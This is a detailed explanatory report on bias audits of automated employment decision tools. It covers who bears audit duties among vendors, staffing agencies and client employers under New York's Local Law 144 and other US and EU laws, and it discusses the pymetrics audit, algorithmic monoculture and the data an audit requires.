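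Age and disability are not on the list, so an employer could comply with the city's law without learning anything about the age disparities at issue in *Mobley*. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require action on the results, so an employer could also comply even if its audit found very low ratios. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

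The rule includes a worked example of an audit that uses a vendor's data from several employers, but the example contains a mistake. It lists a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, but the rates it lists for Hispanic men (43.9%) and Hispanic women (43.2%) cannot combine to 50%. Together, the two groups had 172 applicants selected out of 395, a rate of 43.5% and an impact ratio of about 0.84. Anyone reading a published audit can make the same check, since the combined race and sex categories should add up to the totals for each race and each sex.

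Before using the tool, the employer or agency has to post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The business must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep the summary and that date up for at least six months after the last use.

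Candidates who live in the city must also receive notice at least ten business days before the business uses the tool on them. The notice tells them that the business will use an AEDT and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. It must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, although the rule does not require anyone to provide an alternative. A general notice on the careers page is enough. If the website does not describe what data the tool collects, where it comes from and how long the business keeps it, a candidate can ask in writing and should receive an answer within 30 days.

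AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* reproduces the statute's text, which sets the penalties. A first violation costs up to $500, as does any other on the same day, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so an agency that ran the screener for 30 days without an audit could owe up to $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If all 200 applicants for the supervisor jobs lived in the city and the agency notified none of them, it could owe $100,000 for a single day.

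DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices. The FAQ asks complainants to name the tool, which is hard for someone who was never notified that one was used. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The law does not limit any right a candidate has to sue.

### Which searches by an agency count

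An agency located in New York City has to comply wherever the job is. If the staffing agency in the example has its office in Manhattan and Client A's warehouse is in New Jersey, the agency needs an audit to screen supervisors for that warehouse, but it has to notify only applicants who live in the city. Client A would not need an audit if it ran the same software itself for the same job. If the agency moved to Newark, it would no longer need an audit for that job, but it would still need one for jobs in New York City.

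For other employers and agencies, the FAQ's test is whether the job is at "an office in NYC", at least part of the time, or is fully remote but tied to such an office. The word "office" doesn't fit warehouse work well, but the statute refers to employment "within the city" and does not mention offices. An agency outside New York that fills jobs at a Bronx warehouse would therefore be unwise to assume that the FAQ's wording exempts it.

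The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position, a limit that matters more to staffing agencies. According to the FAQ, an agency may use an AEDT to search a résumé bank or invite applications without an audit or notice. The woman in the example applied to be a shift supervisor at Client A, so her score of 72 falls under the law. She never applied for the scheduling job at Client B. The agency considered her for it on its own initiative, so the score of 88 that put her third on the list probably falls outside the law, even though the same software produced it from the same résumé.

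An audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from using the tool on candidates. The rule defines candidates as people who have applied for a specific position, so an agency that fills many jobs with people already in its files could publish an audit that omits most of the people its software ranked.

### Agencies that only employers pay

It is not entirely clear that a staffing agency is an "employment agency" under Local Law 144. The department's rule borrows its definition from an older city rule on job agencies, which interprets a state licensing law. The state law, in New York State Senate's *Section 171 Definitions*, first defines an employment agency broadly as anyone who, for a fee, finds work for people or people for employers. It then excludes a group of agencies that a separate part of the same law regulates.

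According to the text that New York City distributes to job agencies, these are agencies that find workers for "Class B" jobs and charge only the employer. Class B includes clerical, commercial, administrative, executive and professional work. The scheduling job at Client B is in Class B, and the supervisor job at Client A probably is too. A business loses the exclusion if it does anything else that would make it an employment agency, such as supplying unskilled laborers for a fee.

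If the law is read literally, an agency's duty to audit its software could therefore depend on whether it also supplies warehouse laborers. That would be strange, and the council probably didn't intend it. Under the older city rule, the term "shall include" certain businesses, mostly ones that sell career counseling, so it could cover others too. The FAQ treats agencies as covered without distinguishing between them. An agency that puts workers on its own payroll may also be covered as their employer. For most agencies, an audit costs less than a dispute over licensing categories, so it is safer to assume that the law applies.

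### Relying on the vendor's audit

According to the FAQ, the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool." As Sharma and Molamohammadi note, a vendor can cite trade secrets and decline to take part in one. Many vendors have a commercial reason to help anyway, because customers ask them for an audit they can post.

Vendors and auditors had raised the problem of scattered records before the rule was final. Commenting on DCWP's first proposal, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a vendor wrote that employers often chose not to share data on applicants' sex or ethnicity. Liz O'Sullivan, whose firm Parity audited such tools, asked whether employers could reuse a vendor's report.

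Under the final rule, a vendor may collect data from several customers and pay an independent auditor to analyze it. An employer or agency may rely on that audit only if it gave the auditor historical data from its own use of the tool, or has never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may instead use test data, meaning any data that does not come from real use of the tool. The department has set no threshold for significance and leaves that judgment to the auditor.

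In one of the rule's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months, relying on an audit done ten months ago with test data. The agency may rely on that audit for two more months, because the one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, not from the agency's first use. After that, its six months of data are not enough for an audit based on its data alone. It may contribute those data to a pooled audit or rely on a new audit that uses test data. In another example, an employer with three years of sufficient data may use its own data or join a pooled audit, but may not rely on test data.

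The condition about contributing data is easy to meet. The user must provide its data for the auditor's "use and consideration", but the rule sets no minimum share and doesn't require the contributors to hire for similar jobs. Suppose the staffing agency adds its 200 supervisor applicants to a pool of 19,800 from the vendor's other customers. Its records would make up 1% of the total. The agency could publish the pool's ratio of, say, 0.93, even if its own ratio at a cut-off of 85 was 0.50. O'Sullivan gave the department a similar warning in 2022, using the example of a tool that treats nurses fairly and engineers badly but passes when the auditor combines the two groups.

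The rule also does not address whether an agency contributes enough by handing over scores when it has no answers from applicants about race or sex. The FAQ forbids auditors from inferring either, so these records can only add to the count of unknowns. The agency would literally have provided historical data, but the audit would not show how the tool treated its applicants by race or sex.

### When the agency and the client both use the tool

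The statute, the rule and the FAQ do not specify who must audit and publish when an agency and its client both use a tool. Each business that "uses" an AEDT to screen candidates has the duty, but none of the three texts defines "use", so the answer has to depend on what each business does with the output.

In the example, the agency runs the software, sets the cut-off and decides whose names to send. If it is an employment agency under the law, it is plainly a user. Client A's position depends on what it receives. Client A is also relying on a simplified output if the agency sends scores with the ten names and Client A interviews the top four by score, or if Client A logs in to the vendor's system and sorts the list itself.

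If Client A receives ten names in alphabetical order, the argument is harder to make. The rule counts a recommendation about whether to interview someone as a simplified output, and Client A interviews nobody else, so an applicant could argue that Client A relies on the software's recommendations. Client A would answer that it relies on the agency, which might have chosen the names in many ways. Client A's reading seems better, at least where it had no say in how the agency screened people, but it is weaker if Client A asked for the software or approved the cut-off.

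One audit can serve both businesses, subject to the conditions on sharing, because the statute requires only that the tool "has been the subject of a bias audit". If Client A has used the tool before, it can share an audit only if it has provided data from its own use, but the agency normally holds those records. A contract can require the agency to submit the records for Client A's jobs on behalf of both businesses, though the department has not said whether it would accept that.

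Publication is simpler, because each business can post a link to the same summary. It matters most that the agency posts one, because the woman applied through the agency's website and may never have looked at Client A's. If only Client A posted the summary and notice, she would probably see neither, and ten business days could pass without her learning that software would score her.

### What federal guidelines expect of an agency

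The federal Uniform Guidelines dealt with this division of work in 1978. Section 1607.10 has separate provisions for agencies that devise a selection procedure at an employer's request and agencies that administer one devised elsewhere.

An agency that agrees to devise and use a procedure should determine whether it has an adverse impact. If it does, the agency should meet the guidelines' other standards, usually by showing through a validation study that the procedure is related to the job, or by changing the procedure. The agency remains responsible even if the employer never asked for validation or wanted something less rigorous. The employer also remains responsible, as it does under Title VII.

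An agency that administers someone else's procedure and refers people according to the results should keep evidence of the procedure's impact. If the impact is adverse, the agency has to meet the same standards. It may rely on a validity study that the employer holds, but it should obtain the study and have it available.

The staffing agency in the example does some of both. The vendor devised the scoring, while the agency's recruiter wrote the criteria and set the cut-off. For measurement it hardly matters which provision applies, because either way the agency needs to know how men and women, and people of different races, fare under its screening. The guidelines don't require an independent auditor, a published summary or a yearly schedule. But they go further than New York's law by requiring a response to an adverse impact and by covering the agency's referrals as well as the software's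 scores.

These provisions stay in place until the EEOC completes its planned rescission of the guidelines. *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) projects final action in November 2026, a date that has passed, and an effective date in January 2027.

Federal enforcement is unlikely in the meantime. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An agency that stops measuring its impact may still learn of a problem through a private plaintiff's claim.

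Another federal proposal, made by the EEOC (2026) in July 2026, would end the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the sex, race and ethnicity of their workforces. New York's Local Law 144 takes its categories from that report. If the proposal becomes final, the law will refer to a reporting requirement that no longer exists. Auditors could keep using the old categories, and a court would probably accept that, but the city could remove the doubt by writing the categories into its own rule.

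### How other laws divide the duties

The table applies these laws to the example chain. In most rows, the agency and Client A can have the same duty at the same time.

| Law | Vendor | Agency that runs the tool | Client employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | None; may commission a shared audit | Audit, summary and notice, if it is an "employment agency" or employer | The same, if it uses the tool |
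| Uniform Guidelines (rescission pending) | None specific to vendors | Measure or keep evidence of impact; justify or change a procedure with adverse impact | The same, even if it hires an agency |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) | As developer: document uses and limits, keep records | As deployer: notice, explanation of adverse outcomes | The same, if it deploys the tool |
| California, 2025 regulations | Possible liability as an agent | Keep records for four years | Keep records for four years |
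| Illinois, Human Rights Act | No duty in the AI provision | Not named in the AI provision; general ban on discriminatory referrals | No AI with a discriminatory effect; notice of its use |
| EU AI Act | As provider: risk management, data checks, documentation, conformity assessment | As deployer: oversight, monitoring, logs, notice | The same, if it uses the system under its own authority |

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026. The act would have put duties on both developers and deployers. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, developers would have had to give deployers documentation on matters such as training data and known risks of discrimination, and report those risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, weeks before the act's start date of June 30, so the 2024 act will never apply (Morrison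 Foerster, 2026). Sharma and Molamohammadi's account of Colorado describes the repealed law.

The replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Its remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), a deployer must notify people before a consequential decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, Mondaq reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

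The Colorado law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The ordinary meaning of that phrase would cover a score that counts as much as a recruiter's rating, though New York's rule can leave such a score out. The Colorado law also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). For example, the staffing agency could not make Client A pay for the consequences of a discriminatory cut-off that the agency had chosen.

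California does not require a bias audit, but its 2025 regulations give businesses a reason to do one. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defense. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was and what the business did about the results. Employers, employment agencies and other covered businesses must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. An agency that tested the screener, found a ratio of 0.50 and changed nothing would have created evidence against itself, but a failure to test could also count against an agency. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that state lawmakers were working on bills that would explicitly require testing by employers and developers.

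An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring and several other employment decisions if the effect is discrimination against a protected class, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The provision names only employers, so Client A would bear these duties for its Illinois jobs, even if the agency runs the software and knows far more about it. The law doesn't require an audit, so Client A would have to get the figures from the agency by contract.

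### When a European deployer becomes a provider

The EU AI Act treats software for recruiting, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, normally the business that develops the system and sells it under its own name, which in the example is the vendor. The provider must manage risks, examine its training and test data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for hiring software, whereas New York requires an outside auditor. The developer of the underlying foundation model has separate duties.

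A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority. The staffing agency fits this definition, and Client A could too. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell applicants that the system is in use. Sharma and Molamohammadi list impact assessments among deployers' duties, but for hiring systems Article 27 requires them only from public bodies and private businesses that provide public services. Client A's warehouses would therefore be exempt, but Client B might have to do an assessment because it is a hospital chain.

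Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another business in three situations, and a staffing agency could end up in any of them:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, for example by presenting the vendor's screener to clients as the agency's own. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Moving the cut-off from 70 to 85 would not normally count if the vendor designed the cut-off to be adjustable. Retraining the scoring model on the agency's past placements probably would.
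- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter who asks a general-purpose chatbot to score résumés for real vacancies could make the agency a provider without buying any hiring software.

In these cases the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system. The agency could become responsible for the technical documentation and conformity assessment of a model it cannot inspect.

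The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2, 2027 for hiring systems. Businesses with European applicants should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act before scheduling this work.

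## Choosing what to audit: the model, the configured product or the whole hiring process

An auditor needs to know what to examine before collecting any records. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of the tool, but Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that it is unclear where the tool begins and ends when a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off work together. A business can take advantage of this by defining the tool narrowly. In the example chain, an auditor could examine any of these:

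| Object of the audit | Who can carry it out | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's model alone | The vendor, or an auditor to whom the vendor gives access | Whether scores differ between groups on test cases, and whether the vendor's safeguards work | Clients' settings, real applicants, recruiters |
| The product as one client has configured it | The agency, or an auditor with the agency's scores and its applicants' race and sex | Selection rates at the cut-off the agency really uses | What recruiters and clients do with the results |
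| The whole hiring process (an end-to-end audit) | The agency and the client together, or an auditor who can join their records | Who gets hired out of everyone who applied | Which step caused a gap, unless the auditor also measures each step |
| All clients of one vendor | The vendor, or a regulator or researcher with the vendor's data | Patterns across jobs and employers, including people whom every client's software rejects | Usually, what each employer did after seeing the score |

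Testing the model alone gives the strongest evidence about causes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can choose inputs and see the results without seeing the code. If an auditor submits the same résumé many times under a man's name and a woman's name, and it scores lower on average under the woman's name, the screener is the cause. Hiring records are weaker evidence of cause because the men and women who apply for supervisor jobs may differ in experience. But tests with invented résumés can't show who really applied, where the agency set its cut-off or whom the recruiter preferred.

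### When every step passes and the process fails

Suppose the agency's screener selects 100 of 200 applicants in group X and 100 of 250 in group Y. A recruiter then chooses among the selected applicants.

| Step | Group X | Group Y | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Recruiter | 40 of 100 (40%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Both steps together | 40 of 200 (20%) | 34 of 250 (13.6%) | 0.68 |

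Each step has a ratio of at least 0.80, but group Y is behind at both, so the ratio for the two steps together is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. If a manager at Client A then hired from group Y at 0.90 times the rate for group X, the ratio for the people hired would be about 0.61. Three auditors who each looked at one step could all report that their step met the four-fifths rule.

The recruiter's preference can also cancel the screener's. If the recruiter had advanced 40 of the 100 people from group X and 50 of the 100 from group Y, both groups would have finished at 20%. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defense for a test that screened out a protected group along the way. An auditor therefore needs the ratio for each step as well as the ratio for the whole process.

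In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that a system built entirely from fair parts can be unfair, and that a fair system can be built from parts that look unfair. Their main definition of fairness compares individuals rather than groups. It requires that two people's chances of selection differ by no more than their suitability for the task differs, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They advise auditors that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot establish whether the system is fair.

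One of their results concerns people who apply to several places and need only one acceptance. Suppose two applicants differ in suitability by 0.1, and every employer gives the stronger one a 30% chance and the weaker one a 20% chance. Each employer is fair under the definition. After five applications, the stronger applicant has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one acceptance, and the weaker one has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance. This 16-point difference is more than their difference in suitability allows. It shrinks to about one point after twenty applications, when both are almost certain to have been accepted somewhere, but many people don't apply that widely.

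Dwork and Ilvento found a similar problem with group averages. Suppose every member of group B has a 75% chance of acceptance at each of two employers, while half of group A has a 100% chance at each and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups have the same selection rate at each employer, so each employer's impact ratio is 1. But after applying to both, 12.5% of group A is rejected by both employers, compared with 6.25% of group B. Neither employer could detect this difference from its own figures.

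The agency's limit of ten names could also make the process unfair. If a company assesses candidates in order and stops when it has enough, people at the back of the line may never be considered, however fair each assessment is. Friends and relatives of current employees often hear about a job first, so they may be near the front. If the agency sent Client A the first ten people to score 70 or more, an auditor who tested only the scores would not notice that advantage.

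### The pymetrics audit

An audit of the hiring-software vendor pymetrics in the summer of 2020 shows what a careful examination of a vendor can establish and what it leaves open. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as possibly the first public algorithmic fairness audit that a private company agreed to undergo.

Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, the company has 50 to 100 of the client's strong performers play the same games, and trains a model to find applicants who play like them. It then tests the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The company's policy is to release a model only if its results on the bias group meet the four-fifths rule.

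Because each client gets its own model, the researchers audited the process pymetrics uses to build and test models. They received a blank template of the code, the completed code for seven client projects, and full data for one of those projects. They kept their tests secret from the company. They asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether any model used race or sex as an input, whether a client could get a biased model through the checks, whether staff could release one, and whether the treatment of missing data distorted the results.

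The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed. Its code was correct and used no demographic inputs. Each time they manipulated the employee data that a client would supply, the software either flagged the biased model or produced one that passed the bias test. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping that test and releasing a model, but the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection. Some groups had more missing game data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median of all players. When the researchers filled them in other ways, the model they tested still met the four-fifths rule except at very strict cut-offs.

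Pymetrics paid for the audit under a $104,465 contract with Northeastern University, where Wilson worked. The university received the money as a grant, and the researchers had all of it before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not make payment depend on the result. Several pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, but the audit team wrote up the methods and results.

The audit did not cover much of what happens to applicants. Pymetrics could customize its models and bias tests for particular clients, and one of the seven projects departed so far from the template that the researchers limited their conclusions to the standard process. Clients could move the score thresholds, filter the recommended applicants by résumé and interview whomever they liked. The researchers did not examine the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants. They also agreed in advance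 not to examine combinations of race and sex, and they did not assess whether the games predict who will do a job well.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as accountable AI done well. That is fair to how openly the company and the auditors behaved, but later evidence shows that the tests did not protect all applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The company recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. In 10.62% of positions, however, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Wilson and colleagues had already noted that the past players in the bias group may not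 resemble the people who apply for a particular job, which is one possible cause.

A later audit for New York's law also looked at the vendor as a whole. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gave pymetrics an overall "PASS", with an impact ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants across all the company's models in 2022. BABL AI, the auditing firm, checked tests that pymetrics had carried out instead of running its own. Members of the firm defend this approach in Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, arguing that it is efficient and that auditors are poorly placed to judge the rigor of tests they have run themselves. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping.

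The check missed an error in the published figures. The summary table lists 197,821 men, but the men in the breakdown by race and sex add up to 237,416. The figures agree if the summary table's labels for men and women were reversed, which would mean men had the lower selection rate. The media company Paramount posted this audit, and the bank Standard Chartered posted a plain-language summary, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. Applicants to either company could read about the vendor's average across many employers but not about the model that would score them.

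### Rejected by every employer

Suppose two employers receive applications from the same 100 people, and each employer's software recommends 50 of them. If the decisions are independent, about 25 people get no recommendation from either employer. If both employers use the same model with the same settings, 50 people get none. Each employer's selection rates are the same in both cases, so an auditor with only one employer's records could not tell which case applied.

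Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one employer than the alternative. The concern for applicants is that a low score from one vendor's product could hurt their chances with many employers.

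Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics' records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers to measure how often people were recommended for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to about 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants. If it had made each decision independently at that rate, only about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendation. For every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own benchmark, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

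There were two reasons to expect overlap. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score, although this happened to few applicants. More often, different models scored an applicant on the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application they made through pymetrics in that time.

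For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed a study in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and employers acting independently would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that having no measure of applicants' quality limits what they can conclude about shared rejection. They also don't know how employers used the recommendations, although they think applicants who weren't recommended were very likely to be rejected.

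Evidence from other fields suggests that differences in difficulty explain only part of such overlap. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) found that machine-learning systems in several settings tended to fail on the same cases, and that improving the systems mostly did not change this. In a medical example, cases that two dermatologists got wrong accounted for only some of the shared failures.

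The problem may also affect employers with different vendors, since many vendors now build on the same few foundation models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that large language models tend to make the same mistakes, and warned that this could screen out the same applicants repeatedly. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in these models to unequal rates of exclusion between groups of applicants. An auditor with data from only one vendor would miss this overlap between vendors.

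### Different settings for different clients

Vendors can argue, as Workday has in court, that customers configure the product, so there is no single system to audit. The example chain gives this argument some support. The same résumé scored 72 for the supervisor job and 88 for the scheduling job because the recruiter had entered different criteria.

In the pymetrics data, different settings reduced the overlap in rejections but did not remove it. Bommasani and colleagues had the company score a random sample of past applicants on 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models, about 11% of the total, so no one was unacceptable to all clients. But people don't apply to every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought. It then took 25 applications to push the chance of being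 rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Clients' settings can make it less likely that the same people are rejected everywhere, but how much depends on what the clients share. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found in tests on fairness benchmarks that sharing training data reliably led systems to produce bad outcomes for the same people. When systems shared a foundation model instead, the result depended on how their builders had adapted it. In the example, the recruiter's criteria vary from job to job, but the vendor's prompt does not. If the prompt lowers scores for gaps in employment, it does so for every client. Finding out whether clients' settings outweigh such a shared feature requires comparing results across clients.

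Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of algorithms employers use doesn't change how many people are out of work. In their example, three candidates apply to two firms that hire one person each. If both firms use the same randomly chosen ranking, a given candidate ends up without a job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm uses its own, the candidate ends up without a job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs. Both are one-third. With separate rankings, someone can be every firm's second choice and still not get a job.

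Their argument means that an auditor should not assume that everyone whom one vendor's software always rejects can't find work. Some will get jobs through employers that use something else, and others would have lost out under any system. The argument bears less on which people lose out. Hedden and Raghavan find that a shared algorithm can make the exclusion of a whole group more likely, less likely or equally likely, depending on what one assumes about its biases. They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when a single algorithm is responsible. That advantage depends on someone having the results from all the employers that use it, which is a reason to audit across clients.

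### Choosing an audit for the example chain

The vendor should audit its model before releasing a new version, because a flaw would affect every customer and only the vendor can change the prompt. It cannot know which cut-off each customer will choose, so it should test several cut-offs and a range of jobs. For the same reason, a customer should not treat the vendor's result as evidence about its own use.

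The agency should audit the screener as it has configured it, with the cut-off of 70 that its recruiters apply. This audit best informs the agency's own choices because the agency can change the criteria and the cut-off without asking anyone. It should analyze the supervisor and scheduling jobs separately, since their criteria differ, and repeat the audit when a recruiter changes the criteria or the cut-off. To make later comparisons possible, it should follow Sharma and Molamohammadi's recommendation to log the software version and settings behind each decision.

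An end-to-end audit is the right choice when Client A wants to know whether its hiring disadvantages women or Black applicants, or when a lawsuit seems likely. It requires the agency's list of applicants and Client A's list of hires. The auditor should start with the final result and then calculate a ratio for each step, which takes little extra work once the records are together. If the final ratio is 0.68, the ratios for each step will show whether to begin with the screener or the recruiter.

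The final ratio is unreliable when there are few hires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be supervisors, and Client A hires four men and two women. The ratio is 0.50. If Client A had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 1. The auditor should either combine data from a year or more of similar vacancies, or stop at the last step with enough people to compare and report that the final choice remains untested.

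Neither client can audit across all the vendor's customers. The vendor is best placed to do so, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies consider using their investigative powers to get the necessary data from vendors. The staffing agency can do a smaller version, because it scores many of the same people for Client A, Client B and its other clients. It can count the applicants it has considered for several jobs and never sent to anyone, and compare that number with what independent decisions would produce. The count would leave out the woman in the example, because Client B received her name, but it would include someone who scored below 70 for every job and of whom neither client has any record.

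## Agreeing on data, access and the auditor's independence

Suppose the staffing agency hires an auditor to examine the screener as its recruiters have configured it. The auditor will need records from several businesses, a way to test the vendor's software, and terms that allow it to report a bad result. New York's law puts duties on the businesses that use a tool but gives their auditors no right to anyone's data, so the agency has to get all of this by agreement.

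### The records an audit needs

| What the auditor needs | Who normally has it in the example | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every application for the jobs, including withdrawn ones | Agency | An export leaves out people whose files no recruiter opened |
| Each score and its date | Vendor, and the agency through its account | A new score overwrites the old one when a recruiter edits the criteria |
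| Criteria, cut-offs and limits on names, with the dates of any changes | Agency | The settings page shows only the current values |
| Versions of the prompt and the model | Vendor for the prompt, developer for the model | Updates happen without notice |
| Race and sex | Agency, for applicants who answered | Applicants skip the question, or the answers sit in a separate system |
| Cases where a recruiter overruled the score | Agency | Nobody writes them down |
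| Names sent, interviews and hires | Agency for names sent, Clients A and B for the rest | Each business numbers candidates differently |

The last problem, mismatched ID numbers, is the easiest to prevent. The agency may know the woman in the example as candidate 4471 while Client B's system lists her as applicant 209. If the agency sends its own number with each name, and the client reports interviews and hires under that number, the auditor can follow people through the whole process without seeing their names. The client's managers also never see anyone's answers about race and sex.

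Whoever exports the records also chooses which ones the auditor sees. *Auditing Work* (2024) studies New York's law, drawing on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. One auditor it quotes said that it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave excellent results, and that the city's guidance barely covers sampling. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) is by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run the auditing firm Eticas.ai and its data science. Based on the population figures in some published audits, they suspect that the data did not come from New York. They want the law to require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

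They also point out that auditors depend on what the audited business gives them. They propose that regulators re-examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, running each system alongside its developers. No business can arrange that for itself, but the agency's auditor can make a simpler check by asking the vendor how many résumés it scored for the agency's account during the period. If the vendor counted 4,100 and the agency's export has 3,300 rows, the difference of 800 needs an explanation.

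### Missing answers on race and sex

Applicants may skip questions about ethnicity and gender, and some employers never ask them. *Auditing Work* quotes an auditor on clients who didn't collect this data "because it's sensitive" and then concluded that their hiring could not be biased. Even when applicants answer, employers have good reason to keep the answers from recruiters and the software, so the vendor that scores the résumés may never receive them. Age can also be missing, as Workday says it is from the data in the *Mobley* case.

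Software can fill gaps in demographic data by estimating sex from a first name and race from a surname, sometimes combined with the racial makeup of the applicant's neighborhood. New York prohibits such estimates in a bias audit, so under DCWP's FAQ a business without enough real data must use other employers' data or test data. *Auditing Work* reports that some auditors infer race and gender from names anyway. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. If a business assigned applicants to the two halves at random, the impact ratio would be close to 1 however the tool treated men and women.

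The main argument for the ban is accuracy. Random labeling errors mix the groups together and make the tool look fairer than it is. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.80. If the software mislabels 10% of each sex, the group labeled "men" contains 90 men and 10 women, of whom 49 advanced, and the group labeled "women" has 41 who advanced. The ratio rises to 0.84, or to 0.88 if 20% are mislabeled.

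Errors that depend on names can push the ratio the other way. Suppose the screener marks down only applicants whose names sound Black, and half of the Black applicants have such names. If 30% of that half advance, compared with 50% of everyone else, then 40% of Black applicants advance overall and the true ratio is 0.80. Software that infers race from names would count only the marked-down half as Black, giving a ratio of 0.60.

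Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached a similar view when it audited recruitment software. Its report *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) found that vendors that inferred traits could do so only for gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories such as "white" or "Asian". They generally could not show that the estimates were reliable enough to detect bias. Inferring traits also creates sensitive information about people without their knowledge. One vendor inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity but, instead of using the results to test for bias, let recruiters filter candidates by them.

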